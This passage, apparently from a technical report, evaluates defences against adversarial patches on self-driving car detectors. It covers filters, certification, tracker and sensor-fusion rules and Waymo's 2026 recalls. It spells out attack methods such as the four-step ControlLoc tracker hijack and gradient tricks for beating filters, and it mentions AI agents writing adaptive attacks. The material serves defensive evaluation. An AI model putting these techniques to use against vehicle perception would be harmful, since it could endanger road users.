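| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |

SAC was the best defence for the traffic light but had no effect on the stop signs. It was designed mainly for square, noisy patches, while the stop sign patches had irregular shapes and looked more realistic. A carmaker that tested SAC only on traffic lights would have missed this failure. LGS and Jedi made the smooth patch slightly more effective than it was with no defence.

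The retrained detector did best on stop signs, but attacks on most of the other targets succeeded about 50 percent of the time or more. This agrees with the earlier evidence that adversarial training protects mainly against what the training included.

AdROD, the researchers' own defence, uses a small network to generate ten variants of the detector from random numbers for each frame, so it is not strictly a filter. Each variant receives the picture with its pixels shuffled differently within 4-by-4 blocks. A sticker that fools one variant tends to fail on others, and strong disagreement between variants about part of the picture is a sign that somebody may be hiding something there. The generator for YOLO-small has about 10 million weights, small enough to send over the air.

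The researchers also printed the strong patch, attached it to a stop sign on a private road and drove towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on the unprotected detector beyond 12 metres, hid the sign in 78 percent of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and hid it in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. With AdROD running continuously, the patch worked in an average of 2.5 percent of frames. AdROD was less effective in a security challenge run by another organisation, with a car travelling at 20 km/h. Two versions of the patch worked in 72 and 76 percent of frames without the defence and in 22 and 31 percent with it. The challenge used a camera with a wider view, which made the sign smaller in the picture and may explain some of the difference.

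Attackers who knew AdROD's design but not its random numbers did only moderately better in the researchers' own tests. However, the defence covers only hiding attacks, and Wu and colleagues point out that a false sign would need a different kind of check.

Ma and colleagues, whose posters made production cars display false speed limits, tested existing filters against their posters on the YOLO v5 detector. Most reduced the posters' effect somewhat at higher strength. NAPGuard reduced it least, although it left 97 percent of genuine signs detectable. Another filter caught posters without text but missed those with it. Text also distinguishes many real signs, so a filter that removes it from posters may remove it from signs too.

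*PatchBlock* (2026) describes a newer filter designed for small computers. It divides the picture into regions and measures mutual information, which is how much one set of pixel values reveals about another. Patched regions have unusually high mutual information, so the filter treats them as outliers and simplifies their content until the pattern loses its effect. Like LGS, it assumes that patches differ statistically from ordinary scenes, and an attacker might get around that assumption with natural-looking patches like those in the 2025 benchmark.

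### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers every attack within the limits stated in its proof, so defenders don't have to guess which of those attacks will come next. Xiang and colleagues assumed one patch covering 1 percent of the picture and measured certified recall, the share of objects in a test set for which the proof holds. The figures below are for ObjectSeeker with one of the two detectors they used.

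| Pictures | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes (KITTI) | 82.3 percent | 48.9 percent | 10.3 percent |
| Everyday photographs (VOC) | 58.9 percent | 46.7 percent | 18.0 percent |
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 41.5 percent | 28.8 percent | 15.5 percent |

In driving scenes, the defence provably protects about four in five vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists when the patch is far away, and about one in ten when the patch is on the object. A sticker on a stop sign is an example of the second case. Under the certificate, an object also counts as found if the output box touches any part of it, which may be enough to register a sign but not to steer around a lorry.

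Detection of ordinary objects hardly suffered, with AP on the driving scenes falling from 93.2 to 92.9.

The size limit is a share of the whole picture, so a sticker within it could cover a stop sign completely, and no software could then recognise the sign. In a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, 1 percent is 4,096 pixels, while a stop sign 40 pixels wide covers about 1,600. A sticker on a tenth of that sign covers only 0.04 percent of the picture, so certified recall for such stickers should be higher. But the 30 vertical lines are about 21 pixels apart, so only one or two cross a sign of that size, and there may be no line that hides the whole sticker and still leaves enough of the sign to recognise. A carmaker would have to repeat the calculation with its own sign sizes and more lines. Each added pair of one vertical and one horizontal line requires four more detector runs per frame.

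The limit on the number of patches is just as strict. Two stickers on opposite sides of a sign can defeat any mask that covers only one side. ObjectSeeker can handle this by combining masks in pairs, but 40 masks then give up to 1,600 combinations. In a small trial with two patches of 0.5 percent each, certified recall was 51.7 percent for distant patches and 5.1 percent for patches on the object. These figures are estimates, because the researchers checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions to save time.

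Certified defences also did worse than good filters against an ordinary attack. Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds against one attack on YOLOv3. AP was 32.2 without a defence, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker, a certified defence, and 87.4 with NutNet, a filter. A second patch changed these results by only a few points. Only ObjectSeeker's result comes with a guarantee, and only for some objects.

Certifying that a sign is read correctly is harder than certifying that it is detected. Another certified method, PatchCleanser, works with image classifiers. It covers the image with one mask and then with two, using a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. If the classifier gives the correct answer under every pair of masks, no single patch within the size limit can change the result.

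A mask large enough to cover an adversarial patch on a traffic sign can also cover the digits of a speed limit. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the masking defence PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7 to 4.8 percent of the signs in a German test set. Retraining the classifiers on signs masked mostly near the centre raised this to between 53.5 and 60.0 percent. Accuracy against actual patches rose from about 74 percent to between 81 and 86 percent. At least 40 percent of the signs still could not be certified, and no amount of training can recover a digit that the mask hides completely. An over-the-air update with this defence would have to include both the new weights and the masking software.

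The number of runs is another obstacle, since 36 masks make 630 pairs to check. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two rounds of masking with one, using masks that cover every possible patch position several times, so the work grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's, but on general photographs, not road signs.

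Research papers usually certify test pictures whose correct labels are known. A car runs the masks on unlabelled camera images, so it does not know whether the proof covers the sign ahead. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this for classifiers with a method that can certify the answer for a picture that already contains a patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) offers a weaker guarantee, that the software will raise a warning for every harmful patched version of a certified picture. This helps only if the car can respond sensibly to the warning. The paper extends the guarantee to pictures that earlier methods could not certify because the classifier got them wrong or gave different answers under different masks.

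### Thirty-three milliseconds per frame

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves the car's computer 33 milliseconds for each one, and detection, tracking and planning need part of that time. None of the nine filters in the 2025 benchmark finished within 33 milliseconds. The fastest, SAC, took 44 milliseconds, and NutNet took 71. PAD needed 30 seconds for one picture, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 400 metres.

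These times depend on the code and the computer as well as the method. Zheng and colleagues measured 832 milliseconds for LGS, but in Wu and colleagues' tests it added only about 10 percent to the detector's own time. Wu and colleagues used an embedded computer, which is more like a car's computer than a workstation is, and the detector alone took about 15 milliseconds per picture on it. By their ratios, SAC would need about 84 milliseconds there and ObjectSeeker about 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres. Xiang and colleagues got ObjectSeeker down to 40 milliseconds by using fewer lines, smaller pictures and eight graphics processors, but a carmaker cannot add processors to a car by update.

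AdROD's second mode saves computing time by running the extra detectors only when something looks wrong. A tracker follows each object that the plain detector finds. Real objects usually shrink, move behind something or leave the picture gradually, so if a sign disappears abruptly for three frames, the software switches on the extra detectors. When nothing looks wrong, this mode adds about 3 percent to the computing time. During an attack, the processing rate drops from about 69 pictures a second to 14.

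The delay can cause missed stop signs at higher speeds. In a simulator, the continuous version never missed a stop sign at speeds up to 40 km/h. The version that waits for a disappearance occasionally missed one at 40 km/h, and it misses more when the computer can process only five to ten pictures a second. This version also works only if the detector has found the sign at least once before the patch takes effect.

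### Eleven false alarms an hour

A camera that takes 30 frames a second takes 108,000 an hour. A filter that raises a false alarm on 0.01 percent of ordinary frames would do so about 11 times an hour with one camera, and about 86 times an hour in a car with eight.

Published systems give false alerts far more often than even that. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence that raises an alert when it suspects an attack, gave false alerts on 0.1 to 0.2 percent of driving pictures, which would be 108 to 216 an hour. Choudhry and Das's detector of damaged pictures was 97 percent accurate. If it wrongly flagged 3 percent of clean frames, it would give more than 3,000 false alerts an hour.

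False alarms cluster in time because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a patterned jacket triggers the filter once, it will probably keep doing so while the person is in view, so 11 false alarms might come from one or two people. Requiring an alarm in several consecutive frames removes brief false alarms but not persistent ones like those from the jacket.

To be 95 percent confident that a filter raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours of driving, a carmaker would need to run it on about 300 hours of recorded driving without a false alarm. It would have to repeat the test for each new version of the filter, but it could reuse the same recordings.

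Because attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good filter. If one frame in a million contained a patch and the filter caught 95 percent of those frames, a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent would produce about 100 false alarms for each real detection.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. Blanking out a poster is harmless, but blanking out a pedestrian in a patterned coat creates the error the filter was meant to prevent. To avoid this, the maker can run the detector on both the original and the filtered image and keep the objects found in either, much as ObjectSeeker does. A false alarm then cannot hide anyone, but the car has to run the detector twice for every suspicious frame, and a poster that creates a false stop sign in the original image will still do so after the update.

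## Changing the rules around the model

The car's software applies rules to the detection model's list of objects, such as how long an object must stay in view before the car reacts. A maker can change these rules by update without altering the model or the camera images. The files are small and most rules need little computing time, so a rule change may be the only fix that fits an old computer. But the model remains as easy to fool as before, and a rule strict enough to discard false objects will also delay or discard some real ones.

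### Requiring detections to persist and move plausibly

A tracker typically accepts an object only after the detector has found it in H pictures in a row, and drops it after it has been missing for R pictures in a row. Raising H stops attacks that make a false object appear briefly, such as a pedestrian shown for a moment on an advertising screen. But at 50 km/h and 30 pictures a second, raising H from 3 to 15 means the car travels another 5.5 metres before it starts braking for a child who has run into the road. Raising R helps against a sticker that hides an object for a few pictures at a time, but the car may then keep braking for something that has already left the road.

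In May 2026 a robotaxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, had the opposite problem. It stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic by hand at a junction, but when crossing vehicles blocked its view of the officer, it set off without permission and collided with another vehicle. The software had not kept the officer's command in force while the officer was out of sight, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which draws on a Carscoops report. Waymo finished sending out an update for this on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Sign memory solves a similar problem for stop signs, but it also preserves false ones.

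An attacker can also exploit the tracker's memory. Ma, Wang and colleagues, in *ControlLoc*, a paper from the CCS security conference in October 2025, describe an attack that uses a screen on the back of a vehicle. It works in four steps:

1. For one picture, a pattern on the screen makes the detector report the vehicle slightly to one side of its true position.
2. The shifted box still overlaps the old one enough for the tracker to match them, so the tracker concludes that the vehicle is moving sideways.
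3. For about three pictures, another pattern hides the vehicle from the detector. The tracker assumes that it is still moving sideways.
4. The screen returns to an ordinary advertisement and the detector finds the vehicle where it really is. That position no longer matches the track, so the tracker needs H pictures to accept the vehicle as a new object, while the false track can survive for up to R pictures.

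If the vehicle is directly ahead, it seems to leave the lane, and the car may drive into it. If it is parked at the roadside, it seems to pull out, and the car may brake hard. According to the researchers, an attack on detection alone would have to succeed in at least 98 percent of 60 consecutive pictures to have a comparable effect. ControlLoc needed 2.8 pictures on average.

Researchers tested the attack with a 32-inch monitor on a real car, from four lateral positions, in three kinds of light and against six backgrounds. They recorded five video clips of each of the 72 combinations and ran them through Baidu Apollo's detector and tracker. The attack succeeded in 79 percent of clips, while an earlier attack of this type never succeeded. The rate was 87 percent on cloudy days, 77 percent in sunshine, which made the screen look dimmer, and 73 percent at night, when the screen caused glare.

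An attack counted as successful if the tracker lost the real vehicle, even if no car crashed. To estimate the effect on driving, the researchers fed the measured displacement into Apollo in a simulator. Collisions or needless emergency stops occurred in 77.5 percent of runs according to the detailed results, but in 84.4 percent according to the paper's summary. The attacker had full access to the detector, and the researchers tested no production cars.

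A maker can make the matching rule stricter. If the tracker requires an overlap of at least τ between two boxes of width w, the attacker can shift the box sideways by at most

d = w × (1 − τ) / (1 + τ)

This is a third of the vehicle's width with τ = 0.5 and about 18 percent with τ = 0.7. A motorcycle two metres long crossing the road at 50 km/h moves 23 percent of its length between pictures. With τ = 0.7, a tracker that has not yet estimated the motorcycle's speed could therefore lose it repeatedly and never accept it as an object.

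Other checks test whether an object's movement is plausible. PercepGuard, for example, raises an alarm if something that looks like a pedestrian moves like a car. ControlLoc got past it in 98.8 percent of cases, because the false movement was normal for a car. It got past PhySense, which also considers appearance and interactions with other objects, in 89 percent of cases. A third check, VOGUES, raised an alarm in 95 percent of harmless cases, though its designers built it for trackers that follow a single object. A maker could set a tighter limit on sideways speed, but its cars might then react late to a real vehicle that skids into their lane.

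### Requiring sensors to agree

Patches on signs and vehicles mostly target cameras, so checking camera detections against LiDAR or radar is an obvious remedy. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of the 48 studies in their review proposed defences using several sensors, often without any evidence that combining them would stop the attack. Only seven studies investigated attacks on sensor fusion, and four of those coordinated an attack on more than one sensor.

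How much a second sensor helps depends on the voting rule. If a car has n sensors and accepts an object when at least k of them report it, an attacker has to fool k sensors to create a false object and n − k + 1 to hide a real one. Raising k by one therefore means the attacker has to fool one more sensor to create a false object, but one fewer to hide a real one.

| Sensors | The car accepts an object if | Sensors to fool for a false object | Sensors to fool to hide a real one |
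|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | either reports it | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | both report it | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | any one reports it | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | any two report it | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | all three report it | 3 | 1 |

With two sensors, one of the two attacks always needs to fool only one sensor. The same choice also affects ordinary driving. If the camera misses 2 percent of obstacles and the LiDAR independently misses 3 percent, a car that requires both to detect an obstacle misses about 5 percent, and a car that accepts either misses 0.06 percent. But the second car also brakes for every false echo and misread shadow. For the text on a road sign, n is usually 1, because only the camera can read it.

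Voting of this kind is late fusion. The software has to decide which objects on the sensors' separate lists are the same, and an attacker can exploit that decision. Khan and colleagues cite a "frustum attack" from 2022, named after the wedge of space that a box in the camera picture covers, which keeps the false LiDAR data consistent with what the camera sees. The overlap rule shows why this is possible. Two vehicles of the same size straight ahead, at distances D₁ and D₂, produce boxes with an overlap of

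(D₁ / D₂)², where D₁ is the shorter distance

If a real car is 20 metres ahead and the rule requires an overlap of at least 0.5, a false LiDAR vehicle anywhere from about 14 to 28 metres away also matches the camera's box. A maker can raise the threshold or check the distance against radar. But if the threshold is too high, a slight misalignment between camera and LiDAR will break up correct pairs, and a car that requires detections from both sensors may then ignore a real vehicle.

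Late fusion also has to settle disagreements between sensors, and the result can depend on which sensor has priority. When Ma and colleagues ran ControlLoc against Apollo's fusion software with the camera as the main sensor, the attack still succeeded in 76.8 percent of simulated cases. With LiDAR as the main sensor, the software could often correct the error. An update that gives LiDAR priority could therefore help a car that already has it, but the car would rely more on a sensor that attackers can also fool.

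Early fusion doesn't produce separate lists of objects to compare, so engineers cannot simply add a voting rule, and they have to retrain the network to change how much weight it gives each sensor. Earlier work cited by Ma and colleagues found that patterns affecting only the camera can substantially degrade such networks. An attack that makes the data from both sensors match may be even more effective, because the network has learned to treat agreement as evidence that an object is real.

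Khan and colleagues' simulated infrared and LiDAR attack was meant to demonstrate this. The model gave the false pedestrian a score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car further away in the same scene. The paper shows one example and gives no success rate. The model was PointPillars, which the paper describes elsewhere as a LiDAR algorithm, so the fake camera image may have contributed little or nothing. A real attacker would need a clear line of sight from 10 to 100 metres away, rough knowledge of how the two sensors line up, and timing accurate to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car moves about 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds.

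Some attacks on several sensors don't need this coordination. Khan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which specially made objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. The voting table is based on the assumption that each sensor takes separate effort to fool, so one object that fools all three defeats every rule in it. Using several sensors still makes a sticker or poster much less useful to an attacker, especially if LiDAR can overrule the camera about whether an obstacle exists, but it is not a general solution.

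### Comparing signs with a map

A stored map can check the camera's sign detections in a way that LiDAR cannot. The car can stop at a mapped stop sign that the camera has missed, which defeats a hiding attack, and ignore a sign that the camera reports but the map does not show, which defeats a fake one. But the car will then also ignore genuine temporary signs, and it will stop where the authorities have removed a stop sign, which may surprise the driver behind.

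For speed limits, a maker can avoid some of this with the rule

limit used = the lower of the camera's reading and the map's

If the car followed the lower of the map's limit and the sign's, the taped sign that McAfee's test car read as 85 mph would have had no effect, because the map would still have shown 35. The car would also obey a temporary 30 mph sign at roadworks. But it would slow down for a false 5 km/h poster, and on a fast road another vehicle could then hit it from behind. The maker could program the car to reject very large drops, but some of those are genuine.

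Roadworks are the hardest case, because the road has changed and the map is wrong. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes this as a particular difficulty for driverless cars that use detailed maps made in advance. Makers can send lists of planned closures, but these will not include a police roadblock or a crash. The check also depends on the car knowing where it is. One study in Khan and colleagues' review misled a car's position estimate with false GPS signals, even though the car combined GPS with other sensors. A car that places itself on the wrong one of two parallel roads will compare each sign with the wrong map entry.

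### Limiting speed, braking and steering

Software can also limit how strongly the car reacts to an unconfirmed obstacle, for example by braking gently when only the camera reports it and hard once LiDAR or radar agrees. This makes a projected pedestrian less dangerous on a motorway, but lengthens the stopping distance for a real one. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres, and one that brakes at 3 needs about 32. If a real pedestrian is 20 metres away and neither LiDAR nor radar confirms the detection, the gently braking car will still be travelling at about 31 km/h when it reaches them.

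Steering limits work in a similar way. Under a sideways acceleration a, the car moves sideways by

½ × a × t²

in a time t. With a limit of 1 metre per second squared, a sticker that misleads the lane software can move the car half a metre in one second and two metres in two seconds. An attentive driver has time to correct the first of these. But the car also needs two full seconds to move two metres around an obstacle, and at 50 km/h it travels 28 metres in that time.

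These limits are useless against an attacker who never makes the car do anything abrupt. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a lead vehicle and changed its patterns in response to the behaviour of the car behind. In a simulator, they diverted the following car, which steered mainly by camera, to a destination of their choice on 34 of 39 routes, while it kept driving normally. Their physical test used a small model car. A more suitable rule would raise an alarm when the car leaves its planned route, although every unplanned detour would also trigger it.

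### Keeping cars off some roads

If no rule works well enough, the maker can switch a feature off or restrict where it operates. With the sign-reading cruise control in McAfee's test, the maker could have stopped the car from using the speed limit read by the camera and left the driver to set the speed. Switching off automatic emergency braking would be much harder to justify, because it would remove protection against ordinary crashes to prevent attacks that may never happen.

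Waymo's robotaxis are an example of what a restriction can achieve, though no attacker was involved. In 2026 they repeatedly drove into closed motorway lanes. Waymo's filing to the US road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), describes the first 13 cases. Infobae and Tiền Phong report the next 11 from a later filing.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
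|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Restricted motorway driving again, and updated the software from 16 to 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entered closed lanes | Narrowed the conditions for motorway driving on 6 November |
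| 9 November | Three more entered closed lanes | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, then suspended driverless motorway rides in every market |

Waymo's June update changed perception and rules. In the May cases, the software had failed to recognise the roadworks or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo improved the recognition, raised the priority of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote staff help more. The cars began returning to motorways on 25 June.

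The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, so the update did not end the problem. Judging whether it made the problem rarer would require the number of motorway miles driven in each period as well as the counts. The cars have LiDAR as well as cameras, and LiDAR can detect cones. Working out that a row of cones closes a lane is harder, and an extra sensor does not help much with that.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways. It said that three cars had entered a closure on US Route 101 "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC Audio, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson said this happened on 5 November (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The recall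 filing lists three entries on 9 November. If these were separate from the 5 November incident, cars entered closures both before and after Waymo narrowed its operations on 6 November.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One covers officers directing traffic, and Waymo had already updated the software to fix that problem. The other covers closed lanes, for which it was still developing a fix, and the 4,488 affected cars had only an interim remedy. Waymo said none of the lane closure incidents had caused a collision or injury. Its cars still drive on city streets, and it still tests on motorways with specialists behind the wheel. To get the California ban lifted, it has to show the DMV that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone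 incidents*.

Waymo also tried a partial restriction for flooded roads. By 20 April it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a software fix, according to a recall acknowledgement from NHTSA. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported. Unlike a full suspension, a partial restriction keeps some service running, but it works only if the company can predict where the danger will be.

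Predicting where the model will fail is harder still when somebody is attacking it on purpose because, unlike roadworks, an attacker with a poster can move from the motorway to a city street. Barring cars from motorways would make an attack less harmful, because they would be travelling more slowly, but the same attack would still work on every road that remained open to them.

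## Testing the fix against an attacker who knows about it

Whichever fix a carmaker chooses, its engineers will probably first test the updated software by driving past a sign with the reported sticker on it. If the car now stops, the update has at least narrowed the weakness. Testing a new sticker designed for the updated software would help show whether the update closed the weakness completely.

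### Replaying the reported attack

A pattern optimised on one model, like the false stop sign SIB, often fails on others, so almost any change to the weights can make it fail. Engineers can check for this by retraining the old model from a different random start on its ordinary data, with no defence added. If the reported sticker fails against that copy too, its failure against the updated model is not evidence that the fix works.

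Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, measured how misleading a replay can be. They printed patterns on shirts and trousers to hide the wearer from a Faster R-CNN detector, filmed two people turning in a circle, and counted the frames in which the detector missed them. The table gives this attack success rate, in percent, for some of the versions they tested.

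| Detector | Clothes designed on the unprotected detector | Clothes designed on the adversarially trained detector | Clothes designed on three versions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 5.5 | 76.6 | 64.8 |
| With LGS | 28.1 | 78.9 | 82.8 |
| With Jedi | 78.9 | 83.6 | 87.5 |
| With SAC | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |

Adversarial training failed in three pictures out of four against clothes designed for the retrained detector, although it had seemed to solve the problem when tested on the old clothes. The set of clothes in the last column fooled each of the nine defences in the study at least 64.8 percent of the time, even though the researchers had optimised it against only two of them and the unprotected detector. SAC's figures match the unprotected detector's exactly, so the filter apparently made no difference.

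The adversarial training in this test used only faint changes to the whole picture, so it was not designed to handle the clothes. Li and colleagues' detector, which they also trained on patches, did much better against attackers who had its weights. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using the replay as a test than against adversarial training.

### Putting the defence inside the attack

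To design an ordinary hiding patch, an attacker looks for the pattern p that minimises

average over many simulated views of s(D(view with p))

where D is the detector and s the score it gives the object. If an update adds a filter F in front of the detector, the adaptive attacker minimises this instead:

average over many simulated views of s(D(F(view with p)))

After retraining, the attacker uses the new D. If the update changed the tracker, the attacker can replace the score with something closer to the real goal, such as the number of consecutive frames in which the sign is missing.

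The attacker improves the pattern step by step using the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Some defences make the gradient useless. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 32. A pixel at 100 becomes 96, and so does a pixel at 101, so a small change has no effect on the score and the gradient is zero. A larger change can still affect the score, because raising the pixel from 100 to 113 changes its filtered value to 128.

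Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get round this. The attacker runs the real filter when calculating the score, but treats the filter as doing nothing when calculating the gradient. This approximation is usually good enough because a filter is meant to leave most of a picture nearly unchanged. The attacker can then keep raising the pixel's value until it passes 112 and the filtered value jumps.

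Against a defence that uses randomness, the attacker instead needs to average the gradient over many random draws. Suppose the correct gradient for one pixel is 1 and individual estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. A single estimate then has the wrong sign about 42 percent of the time. The average of 100 estimates has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the wrong sign about 2 percent of the time. Averaging takes 100 times as much computation, which is practical when the attacker needs only one sticker.

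Defences that process a picture many times over cause a third problem, because the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer had to pass through all the repeated steps.

### Nine defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2018, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on blocked or misleading gradients. The researchers' attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. With adversarial training, one of the other two defences, the model still classified 47 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

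They also listed signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason, which engineers can check in their own tests:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random changes fool the model where the optimised attack does not.
- A larger patch or a stronger change does not raise the success rate.
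- The attack falls short of 100 percent even when the attacker may change the picture without limit.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences and got round every one. Most added no protection. The designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it to their own.

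The attacks that worked for Tramèr and colleagues were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. Targeting one or two parts of a complex defence was often enough. Where gradients were hard to use, an attack that used only the model's scores sometimes succeeded. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, so a carmaker that adds a filter to a retrained model should test the combination rather than assume the filter makes it more robust.

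Earlier researchers concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving AI agents a paper describing a defence, along with its code, and having them write the attack. The best agent on real research code succeeded against 21 percent of 51 defences. Another succeeded against 75 percent of 24 simplified exercises but only 13 percent of the real defences. One of the models was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long outdated, so these figures are a poor guide to what an attacker's software can do at the end of 2026. Carmakers can use the same kind of agent to test their fixes.

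### Filters that fell and filters that held

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks against the filters in their 2025 benchmark, and the ranking changed considerably. The adaptive attacks got past some filters, including NutNet, which had been the best against attackers who ignored it.

| Filter | Against adaptive attacks | Explanation by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Easily bypassed | Of the filters that detect or segment patches, only PAD was hard to optimise against |
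| NutNet | More vulnerable than DIFFender | It lacks DIFFender's randomness |
| LGS | Bypassed | The attacker can add smoothness to the goals of the optimisation |
| PAD | Largely unaffected | It uses a complex segmentation model, so the attack's gradients are hard to optimise |
| DIFFender | Less affected | Its diffusion model is random, which complicates the attack |
| Zmask | Held | A patch that avoids excessive activity in the network is a weaker patch |
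| Jedi | Held | A patch without disordered texture is a weaker patch |

The explanations for PAD and DIFFender should worry a carmaker, because they describe the conditions Athalye and colleagues warned about seven years earlier. A complicated model and random steps make a working patch hard to find, but one may still exist.

Researchers have already adapted attacks to diffusion filters. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of the leading automated attack of the time against these filters to vanishing gradients, heavy memory use and randomness, and introduces an attack designed to overcome all three. In *TARO* (2026), a newer adaptive attack called DiffBreak cut the accuracy of two standard diffusion filters to 0.0 percent on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. DiffBreak changes the whole picture in ways that resemble natural images, and the test used an image classifier, so the result does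 not prove that DIFFender would fail against a patch. But surviving one benchmark is weak evidence that DIFFender is strong. TARO's own filter held up much better, but that result also calls for caution because the test used only 64 pictures, repeated three times.

The case for Zmask and Jedi is better. If a patch needs a certain property to work, an attacker who removes that property to get past a filter also weakens the patch. However, how much this protects the detector seems to depend on the patch's size. Zhang and colleagues tested FNC, which resembles Zmask in capping unusually strong activity inside the network. With patches of the usual size, AP stayed above 53 even when the attacker knew about FNC, compared with 37 for the unprotected detector. FNC gave no benefit when the patch was one and a half times as wide and high. AP stayed above 60 against larger patches designed without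 knowledge of FNC, so replaying old patches would not have revealed the problem.

Jedi did badly against the clothes, even though nobody had designed them to evade it. Most patch defences look for a region that stands out, so *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) starts from the picture's own pixels and puts the largest changes where texture hides them. The resulting patches are nearly invisible and got past several leading defences. The test was digital, on image classifiers, and the attacker had full access to the model. A nearly invisible change would be much harder to print and photograph from a moving car.

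A carmaker can therefore treat a defence that held for these reasons as a way to delay attackers. All four defences that held are too slow for a car's camera, so the carmaker would have to speed them up anyway and test the faster versions from scratch.

### Does an attacker on the road have the model?

Some researchers consider adaptive tests too strict. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports results for attackers who know its defence and for attackers who don't, and calls the latter "weaker but more realistic". Against attackers who don't know the defence, combining it with adversarial training kept average precision (AP) at 93 for a patch and 100 for patterned clothing.

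Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that progress on defences has stalled after a decade of research, and blame the assumption that attackers know everything and can query the model as often as they like. Reviewers expect a new defence to be almost perfect but accept attacks that would be hard to carry out. Of the 2023 papers on adversarial attacks at two major security conferences, 21 proposed attacks and 4 proposed defences. *Position* (2025) agrees that progress has been slow, even on simple problems such as faint changes to a picture, but blames weak evaluations.

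Eykholt and colleagues point out that an attacker usually has to probe a system many times, which a defender can notice. In one experiment, they attacked an adversarially trained classifier with full access to it, while a detector looked for suspiciously similar queries. The attack succeeded before the detector raised an alarm in only 7 of 100 trials. Inserting 35 rounds of unrelated pictures between attacks increased this to 25, and they report that longer gaps made the attack succeed almost every time. The detector raised no false alarms on three collections of ordinary pictures and sounds.

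This works for a model on a company's server, where the company sees every query, but a car's model runs in the car itself. Eykholt and colleagues describe a fraud in China in which two people used a modified phone to bypass its camera and feed false images straight into a facial recognition app, which let them try as often as they wanted. An attacker who buys a car could try something similar with its computer, and the maker would not see the attempts if the car stayed offline.

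Results on real cars support the sceptics up to a point, since 28 of the 30 sticker and car combinations that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried had no effect. But the designers of those stickers had no feedback from the cars. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, improved transfer attacks without any feedback. They designed patches using a single substitute detector and low-resolution pictures, then tested them digitally on other detectors and on high-resolution driving scenes. In the most favourable cases, the best patches completely hid at least one pedestrian in 52 percent of pictures on unfamiliar detectors and 54 percent on unfamiliar data.

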